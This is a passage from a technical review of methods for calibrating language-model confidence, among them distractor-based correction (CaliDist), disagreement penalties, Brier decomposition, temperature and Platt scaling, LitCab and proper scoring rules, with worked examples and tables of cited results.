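ECE fell sharply for every model, and Chhikara concludes that answer choices improve the match between confidence and accuracy. But the right answer was always among the options, so random guessing would have scored 25%. If an overconfident model's accuracy rises by 40 points and its confidence stays the same, its ECE falls by about 0.40.

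The table puts an upper limit on each model's average confidence, which cannot be higher than accuracy plus ECE. It equals that sum when a model is overconfident across the whole scale. For GPT-4-turbo, the sum is 82% in both conditions. For the other five models, it drops by three to six points, while accuracy rises by 38 to 40. GPT-4o's average confidence was at most 80% without the options and between 70% and 77% with them. The models may have become slightly more cautious, but nearly all of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. Users who ask open questions cannot get this benefit, because the model has no list of options that includes the right answer.

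Wrong options distracted GPT-4o-mini more than GPT-4o, measured as a share of the answers each model first got right. When shown the options, GPT-4o-mini lost 109 of about 366 right answers (30%), and GPT-4o lost 137 of about 1,520 (9%). Chhikara reports instead that larger models are more easily distracted, because changes from right to wrong make up a larger share of GPT-4o's changed results.

Distractors can lower a model's confidence when they are shown without the right answer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added up to ten misleading distractors to each question and measured the entropy of the model's token probabilities. Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors, meaning the model was less certain of what it wrote. However, accuracy fell as the distractors became more similar to the question. When confidence and accuracy both fall, calibration can improve or get worse.

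### Measuring how far a misleading hint moves the model

In both experiments, the alternatives could change the main answer, which mixes effects on accuracy with effects on confidence. CaliDist avoids this by keeping the model's original answer and using the alternatives only to correct its confidence. Its formula is based on how the model responds to each alternative. Jawad and Caragea designed it for classification and multiple-choice questions, where the alternatives are known.

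The model first answers normally, with confidence p. For every option it did not choose, the program then repeats the question with a distractor in favour of that option. There are three kinds:

- An assertion states the wrong answer as fact, for example "An expert says that the answer is …". The program picks the opening phrase at random from a list of twelve.
- A probe only asks, "Do you think the answer could be …?"
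- A corrupted sample has the false cue inside the question itself. If the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the program might add "This sentence contradicts the premise" to the second sentence.

The prompts with hints also tell the model to rely on its own reasoning, whatever the hint claims. From the k repeated answers, CaliDist calculates two kinds of instability:

μ = (1/k) · Σ (confidence in the new answer, for each repeat in which the answer changed)

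δ = |p − average confidence over the k repeats|

It combines them into a reliability score, and from that into a factor that multiplies the original confidence:

R = (1 − μ) / (δ + 10⁻¹⁰)

corrected confidence = p · 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R − α)))

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Before the last step, the program rescales R to run from 0 to 10. An answer whose R equals α keeps half its confidence, and β sets how sharply the factor rises around that point. For each combination of model, task and kind of distractor, Jawad and Caragea try 100 values each of α and β and keep the pair with the lowest Brier score on 200 labelled questions. They illustrate the formula, without the rescaling, with three cases in which p is 0.9, α is 2 and β is 1.

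| Reaction to the distractors | μ | δ | R | Factor | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always switches, with high confidence | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Mostly keeps its answer but becomes unsure | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Hardly reacts | 0.05 | 0 | very large | 1 | 0.90 |

Because R is calculated by dividing by δ, an answer can keep its full confidence even when the model often switches to another. Suppose a model switches its answer in two of three repeats and gives 90% confidence every time. Then μ is 0.6, but δ is zero because the average confidence has not changed. R becomes very large, and under the settings in the table the answer keeps its 90% confidence. Exact ties like this are most likely with stated confidence, since models often repeat the same round number.

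However, μ did help predict accuracy in the four models that Jawad and Caragea checked. Accuracy was often above 80% or 90% on questions with low μ and dropped sharply as μ rose.

The tests covered seven datasets with four open-weight models and three datasets with two commercial ones, using 1,000 questions from each dataset. The table shows average ECE when the confidence comes from token probabilities. Temperature scaling adjusts all of the model's raw scores by one number fitted on labelled questions, so it needs access to those scores.

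| Model | Uncorrected | Self-consistency | Temperature scaling | Assertion | Probe | Corrupted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.152 | 0.187 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.261 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.052 | 0.044 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 | 0.160 | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.324 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.044 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.206 | 0.199 | – | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
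| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 | 0.175 | – | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

CaliDist reduced ECE to about 0.05 or less for every model, and the kind of distractor made little difference. But much of this improvement could come from the 200 labelled questions, which the uncorrected confidence and self-consistency do not use. On MSciNLI, a set of sentence pairs from scientific papers, Qwen3-8B's uncorrected ECE and Brier score were both 0.386. That happens when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 1 and is wrong 39% of the time. Assigning 61% confidence to every answer would bring ECE to about zero and the Brier score to 0.24. CaliDist with assertions reached a Brier score of 0.228, only slightly better.

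A fairer comparison is with other methods that learn from the same 200 labels. Jawad and Caragea tried two flexible ways of rescaling Llama 3.1's probabilities, vector scaling and isotonic regression. On MNLI, a general set of sentence pairs, vector scaling had an ECE of 0.035 and isotonic regression 0.033, compared with 0.028 for CaliDist. On a set of Twitter paraphrases, they had 0.037 and 0.043, compared with 0.025 for CaliDist. CaliDist's lead on the paraphrases is doubtful, because its ECE is 0.070 in the main results for what appears to be the same test.

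A uniform reduction in confidence cannot change discrimination, so the distractors' own effect is easier to see there. Jawad and Caragea report AUROC, a measure of discrimination, for Qwen3-8B with assertions on four datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Self-consistency | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI | 0.638 | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.700 | 0.505 | 0.776 |
| Yahoo Answers topics | 0.606 | 0.534 | 0.707 |
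| Twitter paraphrases | 0.541 | 0.521 | 0.640 |

CaliDist improved AUROC by 0.045 to 0.101. Self-consistency was close to chance, probably because Qwen3-8B nearly always chose the same option in all 15 samples. A misleading hint can reveal that an answer is unstable even when it stays the same across repeated samples.

The method is much less useful when a commercial model only states its confidence as a percentage. Average ECE for GPT-4o mini was 0.119 without correction and between 0.109 and 0.122 with it. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 0.127 without correction and between 0.123 and 0.130 with it. The calibration of stated confidence did improve in the four open-weight models. In Llama 3.1, for example, ECE fell from 0.180 to about 0.10.

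Jawad and Caragea also extended CaliDist to school maths problems (GSM8K) by suggesting wrong numbers close to the model's answer. Llama 3.1's ECE fell from 0.167 to 0.055, a little below self-consistency's 0.061. Its Brier score was 0.141, much worse than self-consistency's 0.078. Self-consistency may have scored better partly because it also picks the most common of several sampled answers, which is right more often than a single attempt.

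### One reply or separate questions

CaliDist tests each alternative in a separate query, while Tian and colleagues collect all the guesses and probabilities in one reply. Wang and Stengel-Eskin object to the single reply because a model can use simple arithmetic to make its probabilities add up, which hides its inconsistency. In the mufti example, GPT-4.1's high confidence in three incompatible answers was a clear sign that it was guessing. In one reply, it could have written 80%, 15% and 5%. Those numbers are consistent, so they would not have shown that it was guessing, but 80% would still have been far too high.

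Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the two approaches in 2025. In the first, the model listed ten guesses with their probabilities in a single reply. In the second, the model gave a percentage for each candidate separately, and the researchers divided the main answer's confidence by the total, as in DINCO. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. The single-answer column shows results for the confidence the model stated when it judged only its main answer.

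| Model and questions | Single answer | Ten guesses in one reply | Separate questions, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, TriviaQA | 0.364 / 0.697 | 0.538 / 0.596 | 0.069 / 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.310 / 0.791 | 0.341 / 0.604 | 0.232 / 0.870 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TriviaQA | 0.226 / 0.773 | 0.146 / 0.678 | 0.183 / 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.311 / 0.731 | 0.254 / 0.786 | 0.267 / 0.787 |
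| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | not given | 0.338 / 0.632 | 0.213 / 0.607 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, SimpleQA | not given | 0.535 / 0.566 | 0.208 / 0.595 |

Separate questions gave better calibration in four of the six rows, but the single reply had a lower ECE for Llama-3.2-3B and, narrowly, for Gemma-3-4B. The single reply also had a lower ECE for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA (0.186 against 0.194), where the separate judgements came from yes/no probabilities. Separate questions had a clearer advantage in discrimination. Their AUROC was much higher for three of the four small models and tied for the fourth, and only GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the single reply.

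Listing ten guesses did not reliably help, even compared with asking about one answer. It raised ECE for both small Qwen3 models and lowered AUROC for every small model except Gemma. The benefit that Tian and colleagues found in 2023 therefore depends on the model. Qwen3-1.7B remained extremely overconfident in its main answer after writing nine alternatives, with an ECE of 0.538.

The SimpleQA rows are the closest comparison, because both methods used the same list of candidates. But only the second method also divides by the total, so the improvement may come from the division as much as from the separate questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin cite similar evidence from Nafar and colleagues (2025), who estimated the probabilities in Bayesian networks, which are models of how events depend on one another. They got better results from separate questions followed by division than from joint questions.

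Showing a model the alternatives does not by itself make its confidences consistent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about one MMLU option at a time while displaying all four in the prompt, and the confidences still added up to well over 100% on average. A model can use arithmetic to make its confidences add up to 100% only if it writes them together or can see the ones it gave before.

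## How the strength of the penalty affects calibration and discrimination

A larger λ lowers average confidence, which improves an overconfident model's calibration up to a point, but it can also change how the answers rank by confidence. The λ that gives the best calibration therefore often does not give the best discrimination.

### Equal and unequal deductions

Subtracting the same amount from every answer's confidence moves the calibration curve to the left without changing AUROC, except at the bottom of the scale. If a method subtracts 0.2, for example, confidences of 0.15 and 0.05 both become 0, so the two answers are tied.

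A disagreement penalty lowers confidence more for some answers than for others, so it can change how they rank by confidence. The invented example below applies the subtraction form, c′ = c − λd, to three groups of 100 questions.

| Group | Confidence c | Disagreement d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |

Only group B has any disagreement, so λ changes only B's confidence.

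| λ | Confidence in B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.233 | 0.656 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.133 | 0.768 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.723 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.133 | 0.723 |

With no penalty, A and B both have a confidence of 90%, and their combined accuracy is 65%. This gap of 0.25 applies to two-thirds of the answers and C's gap of 0.20 applies to the rest, so the ECE is 0.233. There are 160 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so AUROC is computed over 22,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and exactly half of these pairs are tied in confidence.

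At λ = 0.6, B's confidence is between A's and C's, which matches the order of their accuracies. AUROC rises to 0.768, and would rise just as far at λ = 0.01, because any deduction separates B from A. A low ECE requires a larger deduction, because B is still 20 points too confident at λ = 0.6.

B would tie with C at λ = 0.8. Above that, B ranks below C even though B's answers are right more often, so AUROC drops to 0.723 at λ = 1. ECE is lowest at λ = 1 because B's confidence equals its accuracy. At λ = 1.4, B's confidence is 20 points too low instead of 20 points too high, so ECE returns to 0.133. AUROC stays at 0.723 because the order is the same as at λ = 1.

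ECE compares B's confidence with B's own accuracy, whereas AUROC compares it with the confidence in A and C. The two metrics conflict here because C is also overconfident, and the penalty cannot correct C because its answers do not disagree. Lowering B's confidence to match its accuracy therefore ranks B below C, whose confidence is still too high.

Subtracting 0.25 from the confidence of every answer would reduce ECE to 0.017, lower than any λ can. A and B would both have a confidence of 65%, which is their joint accuracy, and C would have 25%, close to its accuracy of 30%. But AUROC would still be 0.656, and a reader could not tell the reliable answers in A from the doubtful ones in B.

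### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score takes both properties into account, and a standard formula separates them. Sort the answers by confidence into groups, where group k has nₖ of the N answers, confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ. If the overall accuracy is ā, then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base-rate term

- calibration term = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − ā)²
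- base-rate term = ā(1 − ā)

The split into calibration, resolution and base-rate terms is exact when all answers in a group have the same confidence. The calibration term is like ECE, but with the gaps between confidence and accuracy squared. Resolution is high when accuracy differs widely between confidence levels. The base-rate term depends only on how often the model is right, so changes in confidence don't affect it. It is 0.249 in the example.

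| Correction | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.055 | 0.027 | 0.277 |
| 0.25 off every answer | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.223 |
| λ = 0.6 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.207 |
| λ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.069 | 0.193 |
| λ = 1.4 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.207 |

The equal deduction removes nearly all of the calibration error but does not change resolution. The penalty more than doubles resolution by separating A from B, and this gain is larger than the calibration error that remains. Resolution is the same at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1, although AUROC differs, because resolution does not depend on whether the more confident group is the more accurate one. Ranking B below C adds to the calibration term instead, which cannot reach zero while the two are in the wrong order.

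A stronger penalty is worth its cost as long as the Brier score keeps falling. For the subtraction form, leaving aside the floor at zero, the score is lowest at

λ = mean of d(c − outcome) / mean of d²

The numerator is large when answers with a lot of disagreement are also overconfident. In the example, B's average overconfidence and its disagreement are both 0.5, so the best λ is 1. If answers with disagreement are already calibrated on average, the best λ is about zero, even if the model is very inconsistent.

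This rule suits a user who needs the confidence as a probability, for example to weigh the consequences of an error. A user who only wants to know which answers to check first should choose λ by AUROC, which in the example allows any value between 0 and 0.8.

A penalty can also help by getting the model to state confidence levels that it otherwise never uses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that the expected squared error on a question is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and c is the stated confidence. If a model never states less than 80%, its expected error on a question it has a 40% chance of getting right is therefore at least 0.16 higher than if it stated 40%.

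### Penalties that are too strong

Too large a penalty makes the model underconfident, which puts the points of the calibration curve above the diagonal. At λ = 1.4, answers at 20% confidence are right 40% of the time. A user who discards everything below 30% would lose 40 right answers from B and keep all of C, which has only 30 right answers.

In the example, the Brier scores at λ = 0.6 and λ = 1.4 are equally far from the best, but the weaker penalty has the better AUROC. Very strong penalties worsen discrimination further when they reduce the confidence of several groups of answers to zero, because the scores then no longer distinguish between those groups, even if their accuracies differ.

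Underconfidence of this kind also occurs in practice. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) examines Laya, a model that chooses among fixed options. Laya returns the probability of the chosen option and the entropy-based confidence introduced earlier, calculated here from the probabilities of the options. On a set of questions where accuracy was 68.8%, the probability averaged 71.8% (ECE 0.072), while the entropy-based confidence averaged only 46.9% (ECE 0.307).

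The entropy-based score ranked the answers almost as well as the probability did. The average error rate was 0.197 for the entropy-based score and 0.187 for the probability, averaged as a user accepts more answers, starting with the most confident. An excessive penalty can therefore ruin calibration while doing little harm to discrimination, in which case rescaling can repair most of the damage.

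### Temperature and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling correct a model's confidence without using alternative answers. Both are fitted to questions with known answers. They adjust the log-odds of the confidence c, L = ln(c/(1 − c)), which are zero at 50% confidence, positive above it and negative below it. The function σ converts log-odds back into a probability.

- temperature scaling: σ(L/τ)
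- Platt scaling: σ(aL + b)

Temperature scaling fits one number, τ, which is unrelated to the temperature used for sampling. Values above 1 move every confidence towards 50%, and values below 1 move it away from 50%. Platt scaling fits two numbers, so it can also raise or lower all the confidences together.

In the three-group example, τ = 3.5 lowers the 90% confidence of A and B to 65%, which is their joint accuracy. C stays at 50% because the logit of 50% is zero, and dividing zero by any τ gives zero. Temperature scaling cannot move a yes/no confidence across 50%, so it cannot correct answers with 60% confidence and 30% accuracy. Platt scaling can move the two confidence levels in the example to 65% and 30%, which gives an ECE of zero. AUROC remains 0.656 with both methods.

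*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that temperature scaling also leaves AUROC unchanged on four-option questions, but this is only approximately true with more than two options. The study fitted the temperature τ on 1,000 labelled questions and ran its experiments on another 1,000. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 65% on one question, with the rest spread evenly over three alternatives, and 60% on another, with the remaining 40% on a single alternative. At τ = 2, these confidences become 44% and 55%, so their order reverses. Temperature scaling then acts partly like a disagreement penalty that lowers confidence more when the remaining probability is spread over several alternatives.

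In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested rescaling on 1,953 responses to 20 difficult benchmarks. The responses came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.299 | 0.326 | 0.610 |
| The same after Platt scaling | 0.034 | 0.232 | 0.610 |
| The same after isotonic regression | 0.009 | 0.231 | 0.644 |
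| Response length only | 0.028 | 0.237 | 0.566 |

Platt scaling removed almost nine-tenths of the calibration error without changing AUROC. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it merges neighbouring confidence levels when the lower one has the higher accuracy. The merged levels become ties, which probably explains the small rise in AUROC. A low ECE proves little, since a score based only on response length had an ECE of 0.028 (last row).

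*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for two recent methods based on temperature scaling, tested with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five sets of factual questions. One of the methods, Thermometer, had an average ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.595, while self-consistency had an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.736. The fitted temperatures were mostly between 5 and 10. At a temperature of 5, a yes/no confidence of 99% becomes 71% and one of 90% becomes 61%. Ni and colleagues conclude that these methods lower confidence on all questions until it is close to average accuracy.

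### What disagreement adds after rescaling

If labelled questions are available, Platt scaling can correct the raw confidence as easily as the penalised confidence, so the penalty is useful only if it ranks answers better. In the three-group example, Platt scaling the raw confidence gives a Brier score of 0.222. Applying the penalty with λ = 0.6 before Platt scaling gives a Brier score of 0.180, an ECE of about 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.768. λ can then be chosen for ranking alone, because Platt scaling calibrates the confidence values afterwards.

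For this reason, published gains in AUROC are better evidence for disagreement penalties than gains in ECE. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO only with methods that had not been rescaled on labelled data. Rescaling those methods might remove some of DINCO's lead in ECE, but its lead in AUROC on TriviaQA would remain.

Results from Ni and colleagues allow an estimate of what would remain after rescaling. They measured stated confidence and self-consistency for the same model and questions, drawing 20 samples per question. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

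| Questions | Stated confidence | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.28 / 0.702 | 0.04 / 0.902 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.41 / 0.640 | 0.13 / 0.807 |
| HotpotQA (two-step questions) | 0.44 / 0.665 | 0.11 / 0.801 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-step questions) | 0.41 / 0.650 | 0.28 / 0.554 |
| ParaRel (questions built from templates) | 0.28 / 0.708 | 0.25 / 0.629 |

Self-consistency had a lower ECE than stated confidence on all five sets. On the first three it also ranked answers much better, and rescaling would not remove that advantage. On the last two it ranked them worse, and its better calibration came only from lower confidence scores, which Platt scaling could have produced without any samples.

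Hayes and colleagues found disagreement between repeated answers even less useful on difficult questions. With Llama 3.1 8B, several measures of agreement were close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and drawing more samples did not help. The same procedure worked as expected on easy questions with short answers.

Disagreement can still be useful when labels are scarce. Ni and colleagues trained a model to predict its self-consistency on more than 560,000 questions, and then to predict its accuracy on 1,000 labelled ones. This gave an average ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.844, compared with 0.15 and 0.734 from training on the 1,000 labels alone. When every question had a label, the first stage made almost no difference (AUROC of 0.865 with it and 0.862 without).

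*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of rescaling the disagreement score itself. The researchers trained one version of a model to state its self-consistency directly. For the other version, they first replaced each self-consistency value with the accuracy they had observed at that value. This lowered ECE by 0.27, because the self-consistency values were overconfident and the first version had learned that overconfidence from them. AUROC changed by only −0.01, within the margin of error.

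### Published tests of different strengths

Few studies vary the strength of a penalty and report the results. Del and colleagues come closest. They tested the mixing form with weights λ from 0 (only stated confidence) to 1 (only self-consistency). The table shows AUROC with two samples per question.

| Subject | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.734 | 0.842 | 0.706 |
| Sciences | 0.758 | 0.802 | 0.666 |
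| Humanities | 0.704 | 0.749 | 0.633 |

With eight samples, the equal mixture reached 0.884 in maths. Any mixture of the two did about equally well, much as even a tiny λ broke the ties between A and B in the three-group example.

ECE, which the study left out, is unlikely to be so flat as λ changes. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the average mixed confidence moves linearly from the average stated confidence to the average self-consistency. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, its stated confidence averages 95% and its self-consistency averages 60%. The mixture then averages 95% at λ = 0 and matches the model's 70% accuracy at λ = 0.71. If AUROC hardly depends on λ, a user can choose λ for calibration with little effect on discrimination. But if self-consistency averages 80%, no mixture can bring the average down to 70%, and the mixed confidence also needs rescaling.

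DINCO's results amount to a rough test of penalty weights 0, 0.5 and 1. For Qwen3-1.7B, the weight with the lowest ECE did not have the highest AUROC.

The most complete set of figures comes from training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* trained Qwen3-8B to state a target confidence for each of its responses to maths problems:

target = λq + (1 − λ)z

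Here q is the share of the model's responses to that problem that are correct, and z is 1 if this response is correct and 0 if not. The target for a correct response is 1 − λ(1 − q), or 1 minus λ times the share of incorrect responses. The target for an incorrect response is λq, which is higher when the model usually solves the problem. The formula needs an answer key, unlike a penalty applied when the model is in use.

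| λ | AUROC, maths | Brier score, maths | AUROC, other subjects | Brier score, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.681 | 0.325 | 0.592 | 0.389 |
| 0.25 | 0.780 | 0.188 | 0.669 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 0.797 | 0.177 | 0.678 | 0.308 |
| 0.75 | 0.759 | 0.200 | 0.658 | 0.284 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.199 | 0.572 | 0.357 |

The average target for a problem equals the model's accuracy on it at every λ, so in theory λ does not affect calibration. Raising λ reduces noise but weakens discrimination. At λ = 0, every target is 0 or 1, which makes the training signal noisy. At λ = 1, right and wrong responses to the same problem get the same target, so training does not teach the model to tell them apart. With 50 responses per problem, λ = 0.5 removes about 73% of the variance and keeps the targets for right responses 0.5 higher than those for wrong ones.

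When λ is above 0.5, some incorrect responses have higher targets than some correct ones. At λ = 0.75, a correct response to a problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a target of 0.40, and an incorrect response to one that it solves 80% of the time has a target of 0.60. At λ = 0.5, these targets are 0.60 and 0.40. AUROC on maths fell from 0.797 at λ = 0.5 to 0.759 at λ = 0.75.

Two other studies vary the strength of other kinds of penalty. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), removing the calibration term from the training objective made both ECE and the Brier score much worse, and every positive weight tested restored them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty that models faced for a wrong answer on three sets of questions, without correcting their confidence afterwards. Stated confidence did not fall, and ECE and the Brier score stayed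 about the same. Threatening a model with a larger penalty therefore does not replace lowering its confidence based on the alternatives.

### Choosing λ on labelled questions

To choose λ, a researcher needs questions with known answers, and the model's confidence and disagreement for each question. The researcher tries a range of values, keeps the one with the lowest Brier score and tests it on other questions. ECE is a poor guide to this choice because it can be low even when the resulting confidence scores rank answers badly.

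Another option is to fit λ and the scaling together:

corrected confidence = σ(aL + b − λd)

The fitted λ then measures what disagreement contributes beyond the rescaled confidence, and it will be near zero if disagreement contributes nothing. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses a more general version, in which a small classifier uses several confidence scores and the model's record on similar questions to predict whether an answer is right. This consistently beat the original scores, but the best type of classifier differed between tasks.

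The estimate of λ is often imprecise because, in the subtraction form, questions without disagreement don't help estimate it. In the three-group example, only the questions in B count. A right answer there implies a λ of −0.2 and a wrong one a λ of 1.8, and the average over all the questions in B is 1. With 300 labelled questions, 100 of them in B, the standard error is about 0.1. That is barely small enough to distinguish λ = 1 from λ = 0.8, where the order of B and C changes.

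A well-estimated λ may still be wrong in another setting. One reason is that the right value depends on how researchers measure disagreement. In the earlier two-answer example, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.4 cut the expected disagreement from 30% to 11%, so λ would have to be 2.7 times as large to produce the same deduction.

The link between disagreement and error also varies. If B's answers were right 80% of the time on a new subject, the best λ would be 0.2, and keeping the old value of 1 would give those answers a confidence of 40%. In the training experiment on maths problems, λ = 0.5 gave the best Brier score on maths, but λ = 0.75 was better on other subjects (0.284 against 0.308). This difference is probably not due to chance, since the standard deviation of Brier scores on those subjects was about 0.008 across the paper's repeated training runs.

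Changing the model greatly affects the scale of confidence but has less effect on how confidence ranks the answers. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether other models' answers are right, then applied it to four open-weight models it had not seen. AUROC was still 0.79–0.83, but ECE was 0.21–0.30. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers per model reduced ECE to 0.07–0.08, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.05–0.06. A hundred labels may be enough to correct the scale after a change of model, even if they are too few to estimate λ well.

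Good average calibration can also hide large errors on particular topics. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applied temperature scaling to versions of Laya that sort requests to a voice assistant. One version had an overall ECE of 0.045 in Portuguese but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. For versions without task-specific training, the ECE of a typical topic in Portuguese was about three times the overall figure, partly because small groups inflate ECE. Similarly, a single λ for all topics can be too low for one topic and too high for another, and the resulting errors can cancel out in the average.

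## Training a model to lower its confidence in wrong answers

Training can teach a model how far to lower its confidence on each question, whereas a single λ applies the same rule to every topic. The trained model then needs no extra samples or alternative answers for new questions, but most training methods need the correct answers to the training questions.

### Contrasting right and wrong answers

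The earliest of these methods trained the probability a model assigns to an answer's text by comparing right answers with wrong ones. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) used UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model trained to answer questions. They divided each candidate answer's probability by the total for all candidates, which is the division form with λ = 1. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, the model gave "respiration" a confidence of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00.

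Ordinary training raises the probability of the right answer without looking at the other candidates. Jiang and colleagues tried two losses that do compare them (a loss is a quantity that training reduces). With s for the logarithm of an answer's probability, the losses are:

- softmax loss = −log(probability of the right answer / total probability of all candidates)
- margin loss = Σ max(0, τ + s(wrong) − s(right)), summed over the wrong candidates

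The softmax loss falls whenever probability moves from a wrong candidate to the right one. The margin loss reaches zero once the right answer is e^τ times as probable as each wrong one, and the question then stops affecting training. After this kind of training, the model gave "photosynthesis" a probability of 0.83 and "respiration" 0.14.

On multiple-choice tests that the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.095 to 0.065 with the softmax loss and 0.057 with the margin loss, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. On a harder set covering many subjects, ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.161 and 0.144 respectively. It hardly changed on questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. These figures include the confidence in every candidate, even those the model rejected, so they cannot be compared with an ECE for main answers alone.

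Much of the overconfidence remained after training. Temperature scaling roughly halved the remaining ECE on the harder set, from 0.144 to 0.075. On the easier tests, combining temperature scaling with other methods left the model underconfident in its top answers. The best temperature was 1.35 for the training questions but only 1.13 for the test questions.

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LitCab*, applied the contrast to answers that a model writes freely. They left the language model, Llama 2 7B, unchanged and added one linear layer, which uses the model's internal state to adjust the score of each possible next token. The layer adds less than 2% to the number of parameters. For each short-answer question, the right answer comes from the answer key and three wrong ones come from the model's own samples. With p for the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, the loss is

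Σ max(0, 1 + p(wrong) − p(right)), summed over the three wrong answers

Suppose the right answer has a p of 0.5 and the wrong ones have 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The three terms are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.7, so the loss is 2.7. Lowering one wrong answer's p by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.1, and raising the right answer's p by 0.1 reduces it by 0.3.

Since p is between 0 and 1, none of the terms can be negative and the max has no effect. The loss keeps falling until p is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong ones. It doesn't favour 60% confidence for an answer that is right 60% of the time, so any improvement in calibration has to come from how the training works out in practice. The table shows ECE on eight tasks.

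| Task | Original | Temperature scaling | LitCab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.171 | 0.165 | 0.101 |
| SciQ | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
| TriviaQA | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.138 | 0.161 | 0.105 |
| WikiQA (one-sentence answers) | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.075 |
| Biographies | 0.169 | 0.246 | 0.166 |
| Encyclopaedia-style descriptions | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| QAMPARI (questions with many right answers) | 0.290 | 0.303 | 0.096 |

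The average fell from 0.137 to 0.093, but QAMPARI accounts for more than half the improvement. On the five short-answer tasks (the first five rows), LitCab averaged 0.089, compared with 0.125 for self-consistency with ten samples. Self-consistency was clearly better on TruthfulQA (0.060).

Liu and colleagues designed LitCab to change how answers rank by confidence, which temperature scaling did not do in these tests. But the ranking barely improved. Averaged over the eight tasks, the more confident half of the answers was right 46.1% of the time with LitCab and 45.9% with temperature scaling. LitCab seems mainly to have corrected the scale of the confidence.

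### Rewards that favour honest confidence

More recent methods train the confidence that a model states. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Two rewards are common, where c is the stated confidence:

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | ln c | ln(1 − c) |
| Brier | −(1 − c)² | −c² |

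Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The logarithmic reward is then p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c) on average. Its slope with respect to c is

p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c)

The slope is positive when c is below p, zero when c equals p and negative when c is above p, so the average reward is highest at c = p. The Brier reward is the negative of the squared error, which averages (c − p)² + p(1 − p), as noted earlier, so this reward is also highest on average at c = p. With a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of −0.673 under the logarithmic reward and −0.24 under the Brier reward. Stating 90% lowers these averages to −0.984 and −0.33.

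Statisticians call rewards with this property proper scoring rules. CogAlign's reward, which uses an absolute difference, is not one. The two rules in the table differ most on confident errors. The penalty for a wrong answer at 99% confidence is 4.6 under the logarithmic rule and 0.98 under the Brier rule. At 99.9%, the penalties are 6.9 and 1.0. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so researchers usually keep the confidence slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

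Unlike a disagreement penalty, both rewards also penalise an error that the model repeats in every sample.

### Training the confidence alone

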